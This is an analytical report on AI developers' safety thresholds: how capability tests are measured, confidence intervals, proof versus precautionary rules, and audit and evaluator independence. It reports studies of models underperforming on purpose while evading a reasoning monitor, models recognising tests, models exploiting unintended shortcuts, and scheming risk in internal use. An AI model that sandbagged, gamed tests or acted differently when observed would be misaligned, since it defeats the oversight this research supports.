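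*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But it is unclear what Anthropic's determination triggers. Anthropic requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If the company only forecasts crossing the threshold, it could argue that no such model exists yet. Crossing the threshold does not require a pause either.

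### The EU's risk tiers

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have less freedom to leave these questions open. For each systemic risk they identify, they must normally define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on a model's capabilities. They may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to misbehave or an estimate of the risk itself. They may use different criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, where tiers are mandatory.

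At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. This keeps a developer from running out of thresholds, which became a real problem with Astra. OpenAI, which signed the code, has no cyber level above Critical in its Preparedness Framework, so it would need to define a further tier there or in the separate framework it wrote for regulators.

The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, controls that attackers may bypass, and improvements to the model after testing. It may proceed with developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must act, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

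The EU's code leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that Campos and colleagues want regulators to make. A developer could satisfy much of the code with risk tiers that are clear and measurable but far too lenient. The AI Office could challenge the developer's justification for its tiers, but it has no official number to compare them with. The code's drafters may have had little choice, given how poor the risk estimates are.

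### When a competitor drops its safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

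The argument for such a clause is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If an unfiltered model is freely available, another developer's strict filter mostly inconveniences honest users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems.

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. Suppose one developer's safeguards let 10% of misuse attempts through. A second developer could let its own rate rise from 1% to 5% and still be more careful than the first. A third could then cite the second to justify relaxing its safeguards. Each decision would be defensible, but attackers would have more models to choose from.

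A fixed tolerance already covers much of what the clause is meant to address. In the worked example, if attackers moved to an unprotected rival, attempts on the developer's own model would fall from 20 to perhaps 5, and the limit on p would loosen fourfold. The body could relax its safeguards to that extent without a special clause, and it would have to tighten them again if the attackers came back.

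Anthropic's clauses do the opposite, promising more caution when competitors are careful. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. But a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report in which comparisons with other developers play a major role in the decision to proceed. This approval is a real constraint because it prevents the chief executive from using competition to justify proceeding without their agreement.

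### Moving the goalposts

Critics of safety frameworks accuse developers of rewriting a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic's record is the easiest to examine because the company publishes a log of its changes.

The timing of some changes to these standards looks bad. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

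In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's lower research threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy containing this threshold with one that has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic concedes, however, that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

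The reply to the charge is that the early thresholds were badly specified, and there is good evidence for this too. In the first version of the new policy, the research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive, which would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress slowed. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some capabilities were bound to be described poorly, because the people describing them had never seen them.

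But poor wording can justify only a change to the wording, and the most important change in February 2026 was to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now says it can't commit alone to its strictest recommendations, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then.

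The July revision made the research threshold harder to cross, which would normally support the critics. But four months later Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, based on a forecast it could easily have kept private. A company determined never to reach its own threshold would not have done that. Anthropic did, however, risk less by declaring this than it would have a year earlier, when crossing a threshold could still have stopped a release.

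## Measuring whether a threshold has been crossed

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling, so even with that much access, METR couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

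Measurements close to a threshold often don't show whether it has been crossed, so a governing body needs to know how people made the measurement and what to do when the result is inconclusive.

### From the test to the report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives enough detail to follow one measurement from start to finish. OpenAI worries that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It believes a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it tests whether the model can supply that skill.

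OpenAI designed the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by doing experiments, and kept them unpublished so that no model could learn the answers in training. The threshold is 80%, the score experts get when the most common expert answer to each question is taken as their answer. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can do this kind of preparation before the final model exists. In the busy weeks before release, the developer then only has to run the test and search for unforeseen risks.

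Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may do badly because its instructions are poorly written, it lacks a useful tool, or it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tried different prompts and supporting software, and for its most sensitive biology tests it also used a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone else might find a better method.

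Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, well below the threshold, but it also refused many of them. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as correct. That score was 90%, which is above the threshold.

The remaining steps are to estimate the error in the score, compare the score with the threshold and record the decision. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests of laboratory skill, although OpenAI suspects that two of the four have become too easy. As a precaution, the company decided to treat Astra as highly capable in biology, and it recorded this decision in the system card.

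Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar procedure. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside organisations contributed to both companies' assessments.

| Step | Who did it for Astra and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Design the test | The developers, with specialists such as Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Draw out the model's full ability | The developers and outside testers; SecureBio tested Astra with its usual filters switched off |
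| Score the answers | Mostly the developers; Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded Mythos 5.1's RNA designs |
| Estimate the error | Usually whoever analysed the scores |
| Compare with the threshold | The developers |
| Record the decision | The developers, in a system card |

Government institutes may also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It completed four tests but not the more realistic ones, in which the model works through a long task, and it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. Outsiders supply much of the evidence, but the developer usually decides whether it shows that a threshold has been crossed.

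### How far off a score could be

Suppose the fictional hospital group's analysts review 200 sepsis cases and find that the tool caught 164 of them, or 82%. The standard requires at least 80%, so the tool appears to pass. But a different set of 200 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure, perhaps 79%.

A confidence interval shows how large this effect of chance could be. If the analysts drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the tool's true catch rate. A good method for percentages is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which OpenAI uses for some of its charts. If p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the interval is

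[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a tool catches 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives an interval with no width, as if the tool could never miss.

For 164 cases out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 87%. The hospital has therefore shown neither that the tool meets the 80% minimum nor that it falls short. To show that it meets the minimum, the hospital would have needed the tool to catch at least 172 of the 200 cases, or to maintain its 82% rate over about 1,540 cases. A hospital group that sees 200 cases a quarter would need almost two years to collect that many, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the software.

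The same reasoning applies to a ceiling. A hypothetical developer must act if its model can solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model solves 20 out of 50, or 40%, but the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so its true success rate could be above the ceiling. If the model solved 40 out of 100, the interval would run from about 31% to just under 50%, and the developer could barely rule out a crossing. Both scores are 40%, so a governing body that receives only the score and the ceiling can't tell whether a crossing has been ruled out.

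Ignoring the interval amounts to tossing a coin in the hardest cases. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, considers a factory that approves any process whose measured score reaches the required level. If a process's true performance is exactly at that level, the paper finds, the factory will approve it about half the time.

A small test can still show which of two models is better when the difference is large. In one of OpenAI's new cybersecurity tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol, so Astra is very probably better at this kind of task, though it is unclear by how much.

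In OpenAI's laboratory questions, too, the decision about refusals created more doubt than chance did. If each of the 60 questions counts once, the interval around the 63% score runs from about 51% to 74%, entirely below the 80% threshold, and the interval around the 90% score runs from just under 80% to 95%.

The more tests a safety argument relies on, the greater the chance that at least one result is wrong. With ten independent 95% intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on sensors for automated driving, addresses this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of results the argument relies on. This makes each interval wider, so the developer needs more data to reach a firm conclusion.

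### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a filter gets through n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A filter with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through all n trials without a failure. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

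Thirty trials without a failure show only that a filter fails less than about 10% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester takes 30 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, because a filter that detects one version will probably detect the others. Attackers also look for a filter's weak spot and then keep using it. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by letting the attacker adapt to Astra's answers. Astra succeeds only if it resists every attempt the attacker has time to make.

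Astra also never went after forbidden targets in the test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### What more trials can't fix

A larger sample makes an interval narrower, but it doesn't make the test more like the real world. In one Anthropic test, a model designs fragments of viral DNA that can get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic scoring may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would never produce a functioning virus. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test that graded Astra against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results, because a higher score could have meant only that Astra had learned to copy the other model's mistakes.

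Models can also reach the right answer in ways the test's designers didn't intend. In one hacking exercise, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different one it recalled. In a protein test, some early versions of the model inferred that there was only one correct answer from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, which a governing body that sees only scores can't do.

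METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress has a milder version of the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while real research often has no clear answer.

Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone make a weapon. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. In an RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when Anthropic gave it more time and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. A patient attacker could do something similar. Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced scientists find it hard to get the most out of its models.

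A model could, in principle, deliberately hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions, and Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming in ordinary use, but a monitor that misses most deliberate mistakes wouldn't provide much reassurance if a model did.

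Tests of how a model behaves are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. In its behavioural audits, Anthropic looked for signs of this using tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of the transcripts. The share for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already listed as a limitation that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

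Finally, tests become less informative as models improve. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests that it used for the level below Critical, and Astra scored 100% on one of their replacements even at its lowest reasoning setting. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research on new models, because recent ones have beaten the best human scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

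When tests saturate, developers use judgement instead. Anthropic now relies largely on its staff's experience of working with a model and on measures of how quickly the company is progressing. This evidence relates more directly to the threshold but is easier to get wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how staff used its models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

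### Two rules for an unclear result

When a measurement's uncertainty range includes the threshold, a governing body can follow one of two rules. Under a proof rule, it acts only once someone has shown that the system has crossed the threshold. Under a precautionary rule, it acts unless someone has shown that the system has not crossed it. The measurement alone would therefore lead to action only under the precautionary rule.

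| Measurement | 95% interval | Threshold | Proof rule | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, 50 tasks | 28% to 54% | 50% ceiling | Carry on | Act |
| Invented model, 100 tasks | 31% to just under 50% | 50% ceiling | Carry on | Carry on |
| Sepsis tool, 200 cases | 76% to 87% | 80% minimum | Keep using the tool | Return to manual screening |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 2 times | Carry on | Act |

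Both rules produce errors. Suppose the ceiling is a 50% success rate and the test has 50 tasks. If a model's true success rate is 60%, the proof rule will fail to trigger about two times in three. If the true rate is 40%, the precautionary rule will trigger unnecessarily about two times in three. With 200 tasks, both error rates fall to about 17%. A body that can't run more tests has to decide which error would be worse, and for a catastrophic risk, missing a crossing is usually worse.

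The rules also give developers different incentives. The proof rule rewards a developer for leaving results undetermined, because testing less widens the intervals and makes the developer less likely to have to act. The driving-sensor paper warns that an undetermined result "can hide an exceeded limit". Under the precautionary rule, a developer's best chance of avoiding unnecessary safeguards is to test more.

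The main objection to the precautionary rule is that it may apply to every new model. If models already score near the maximum on the tests, and a model might be hiding its abilities, nobody can completely rule out that it has crossed the threshold, so a body that applied the rule strictly would have to act every time. That is tolerable if acting means adding a filter, but much less so if it means halting development.

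Anthropic's best-known use of the precautionary rule, at the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was of the less disruptive kind. The company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated its stricter safeguards, including filters against dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model. gentic.news compares this decision with the company's handling of later models. If the safeguards were unnecessary, Anthropic had spent some money and inconvenienced some biologists, but it still released the model on time.

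The rule had larger consequences on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The company also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

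OpenAI did not declare Astra Critical until September 1. If the rule had required proof before acting, OpenAI could have waited until then, and a model with these abilities would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. The case supports acting early, but OpenAI's response was milder than the halt its framework prescribed. This suggests that a company is more willing to act on doubt when it can choose a milder response.

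Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop them. It restricted access to some biology research abilities anyway. This may protect the public as much as declaring the threshold crossed would. The drawback is that the threshold then has less influence on which safeguards are used. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place.

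In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons either, but reasonably asks what score would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic's weapons assessment combines expert ratings, exercises and automated tests, and there is no published formula for turning the results into a verdict. Some judgement is unavoidable, but unless the company says in advance what would change its conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether it judged carefully or chose the convenient answer.

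Anthropic came closer to the proof rule on its research threshold, which is the most disputed threshold. In August 2026, it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold.

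METR's estimate of 1.9 came three months later, and whether it crosses the threshold depends on how the threshold's wording is interpreted. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the policy as counting expected progress and requiring only a plausible link to AI, and therefore thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead looks for a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, short of a doubling.

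There are other reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. It comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

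These numbers don't prove that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but they are far from ruling it out. The disagreement is therefore largely about which rule applies. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy leans towards precaution, because a threshold that includes expected progress and plausible causes doesn't require proof. A few days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

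A governing body can prevent much of this argument by choosing its rule before anyone sees the results. The hospital's AI committee could decide that a ward keeps the sepsis tool if the whole interval is above 80%, and returns to manual screening if the whole interval is below 80%. But on a ward with 50 cases a year, 35 to 45 catches would leave the result unclear. For those wards, the committee could require nurses to screen the highest-risk patients by hand while the quality office reviews more records. It could also set a date after which an unclear result counts as a failure.

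## Checking compliance: reviews, audits and incident reports

A rule for unclear results is useful only if someone takes the measurements and they reach a person who will apply the rule. Managers who expect bad news may delay reporting it, and a governing body receives no reports about systems it doesn't know exist. Most bodies therefore combine several checks.

### Seven kinds of check

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | How people evade it |
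|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Declarations from departments, purchasing records | A list of AI systems, each with an owner | A department calls its tool "analytics", or a vendor adds AI to software the organisation already uses |
| Review before release | Test results, planned controls, intended use | Approval, refusal or conditions | A team calls the release a trial, or changes the system after approval |
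| Continuous monitoring | Logs and samples of the system's output | A warning when an indicator crosses its threshold | Someone narrows what the logs record or sets the alarm too high |
| Internal audit | Documents, interviews, repeated tests | A report to the directors | Managers steer auditors towards tidy projects |
| Outside audit | Whatever evidence the organisation agrees to show | An opinion against stated criteria | The organisation picks a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
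| Incident reports | Accounts of harm and near misses | A record of causes and repairs | Staff put the incident down to a user's mistake |
| Protected channels for staff | Concerns from individuals | An investigation that bypasses the managers concerned | Managers work out who complained |

The inventory comes first because the other checks mostly cover systems listed in it. The fictional hospital group can compare departments' declarations with its purchasing records and network traffic. This will reveal undeclared tools, though probably not a chatbot that a doctor uses on a personal phone.

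Monitoring reveals only what someone decided to log. The sepsis tool's log lists its alerts, so it can't show a patient the tool ignored.

Incident reports have a similar gap. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to their Medicare patients, often because staff didn't recognise an event as something to report. Staff can easily overlook a sepsis case that a tool missed, since the patient was already ill and the tool did nothing visible. A governing body shouldn't assume that few reports mean little harm until it has compared them with harm it found by other means.

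### A shortfall at the hospital

In the hospital group's latest quarterly check, the tool caught 142 of 200 sepsis cases, or 71%, against the required 80%. The whole 95% interval, about 64% to 77%, is below 80%, so the tool has failed under both the proof rule and the precautionary rule.

The tool caught 27 of 60 cases (45%) on the surgical wards and 115 of 140 (82%) elsewhere. The interval for the other wards runs from about 75% to 88%, which leaves their result unclear. The AI committee had agreed in advance what should happen next.

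| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Quality office | Tells the medical director, the chief nurse and the committee's chair in writing |
| Within 24 hours | Medical director | Returns the surgical wards to manual screening; elsewhere, nurses screen the highest-risk patients by hand |
| Within 7 days | Medical director | Reports the probable cause and whether any of the 58 missed patients came to harm |
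| Within 30 days | Vendor and IT department | Repair the tool and test it on past records |
| Day 30, if the repair fails | AI committee | Switches the tool off on every ward and tells the directors |
| After the next quarterly check | AI committee | Closes the case or orders more work |

The quality office sends the figure to the chair and the medical director at the same time, so the director can't withhold it while looking for an explanation.

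The cause was a software update early in the quarter that made the tool ignore high temperatures in the days after an operation. Two controls should have caught it. The IT department was supposed to test every new version on past records, but the signed report in its files was for the previous version. The quality office was supposed to take an extra measurement after each update, but nobody had told it about this one. Both controls failed because they depended on the IT department noticing the update, and it didn't. The committee now requires the vendor to notify the quality office of updates directly.

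To test the corrected version, the IT department replays the group's last 1,000 sepsis cases, about five quarters' worth. The tool must catch at least 825 of them for the whole interval to lie above 80%. About 300 of the cases are surgical, and it must catch at least 254 of those. The replay also includes patients without sepsis, so that the department can check the requirement on false alarms.

If the tool passes, it returns to the surgical wards, but the case stays open until the next quarterly check confirms the result on new patients. The quality office then recommends closure, rather than the medical director or the vendor, who both have an interest in ending the case. A few months later, internal audit checks whether anyone tested the most recent update.

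### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal audit is routine at banks, but Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no sign of it at the leading AI developers. He proposes that each of them set up a permanent internal audit team, whose head would tell the directors how far to trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer.

Much of the team's work would concern tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers may leave out a test, so auditors would examine how the company chooses its tests and find out what its competitors test for. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones and check how often their predictions were right. The people who interpret a result often built the model and want to release it, so auditors could sit in when they discuss results and challenge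 convenient interpretations. Most tests record what a model does but not why, so auditors with enough technical skill could check whether the model can deceive its testers.

Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett points out that a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may complete every required step without asking whether the safeguards work. Auditors can't detect this from the finished safety report, but they might if they attend the meetings and interview the engineers.

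The internal audit team could also take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer may trust the auditors more than they trust a manager, and because the auditors work for the company, the engineer can show them secrets that would be risky to share with an outsider.

Research from other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies probably also hire better auditors, so it's unclear how much the auditors themselves contribute. AI developers would have a harder time finding good auditors because few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett also notes that no method for auditing the most advanced AI existed when he wrote. He suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance specialists in auditing. He warns that a company's reputation can depend more on being seen to have auditors than on what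 they do.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions, including who should staff the audit team and how often it should carry out audits. Hiring an outside firm makes the team more independent but lets more people see the company's secrets. If audits are frequent, they can keep up with changes to the models, but they take more of the engineers' time.

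### Models used only inside the company

A review before public release comes too late if the developer's staff are already using the model, and it never happens if the developer doesn't release the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have good commercial reasons to withhold a model that automates AI research, because it may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

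Stix and colleagues want developers to test a model before their staff start using it, particularly for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. A written policy would then specify which employees may use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access and the sales team none. The policy would also cover use by other AI systems, since one model may give instructions to another. It could cap the share of critical code that a model writes without a human check.

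A technical team would watch how people use the model, and an oversight board would decide on access. The board could review usage every day, audit permissions after a near miss, and hear concerns through an internal reporting channel. Software would flag unusual requests and lock out users who break the rules. Stix and colleagues suggest the board could be an outside group or a team within a government agency. A board of employees would face the same pressures as any other internal body.

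The main difficulty is volume. When AI agents do much of a company's work, people can't read all the logs, so the company needs other models to read them. OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes, so a clean report from a similar monitor wouldn't prove much. Staff could also avoid the policy by describing everyday use as testing. The simplest way to prevent this is to apply the rules whenever a model can reach real code, data or networks, whatever the team calls the activity.

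### GPT-4 in India

The definition of a release also matters for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, and that certain capabilities triggered a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It said GPT-4 had been through this process.

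In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge and without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

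Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the missing approval to The New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. Microsoft later corrected this and acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed beforehand. OpenAI's response is less clear, because the claim that it objected comes from the investigation and not from a public statement at the time.

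Microsoft's 2023 account can still be true, because a board can review a model before its launch and miss an earlier trial. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a small test counts as a deployment. It should, because the people in India were using an unreviewed model whether Microsoft called it a test or a product. The companies could have built the rule into their software, so that nobody could connect a model to users without the board's approval.

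### The dispute over outside auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have until the end of December to hire outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from the accreditation and minimum qualifications Desai recommends. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also has a commercial interest in the rules he calls for in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Even so, letting a company choose between a cheap, lenient audit and an expensive, demanding one is an obvious problem.

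Specialist evaluators such as METR, the main alternative to audit firms, know more about models but less about checking controls and evidence. Desai concedes that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, which is a problem for both groups.

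Specialist evaluators also have close ties to the people they evaluate. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges adds that METR lacks the staff for the job and wouldn't count as independent under accountants' rules. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

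METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence in METR's favour, but readers can't know what a more distant evaluator would have written. Schuett also notes that METR sees itself as a research organisation rather than an auditor.

Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or give them other significant business. It also says that evaluators should control what they publish and take no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could still pay a fixed fee, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism.

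The forum also has a longer independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. Its employment check misses people who recently left a developer or have a job offer from one. It is lenient about family and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also doesn't address an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will end its access. Better wording would easily close all of these gaps except the last, which would remain for as long as developers decide who gets access.

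### The rules for financial auditors

Campaigners often cite accountants as the model for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for example, says that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. But accountants' independence depends on detailed rules, many of which followed a scandal. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

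| Question | Auditors of US public companies | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Accounting firms registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Organisations with deep technical expertise in the risk |
| Who pays? | The company, but independent directors choose the auditor and the fee can't depend on the result | Anyone, if the payment doesn't depend on the findings |
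| May the auditor sell the company other services? | Not bookkeeping, financial system design or internal audit, among others | No other significant business |
| May the auditor's staff join the company? | Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job there | Evaluators must disclose and reduce conflicts of interest |
| What if access is poor? | The auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one | Evaluators must disclose what access they had |
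| Who checks the auditor? | The oversight board inspects firms and can fine them | Several evaluators work at each company and may publish their disagreements |

The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is that AI evaluators still have no inspector of their own, although *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar oversight board for AI auditors.

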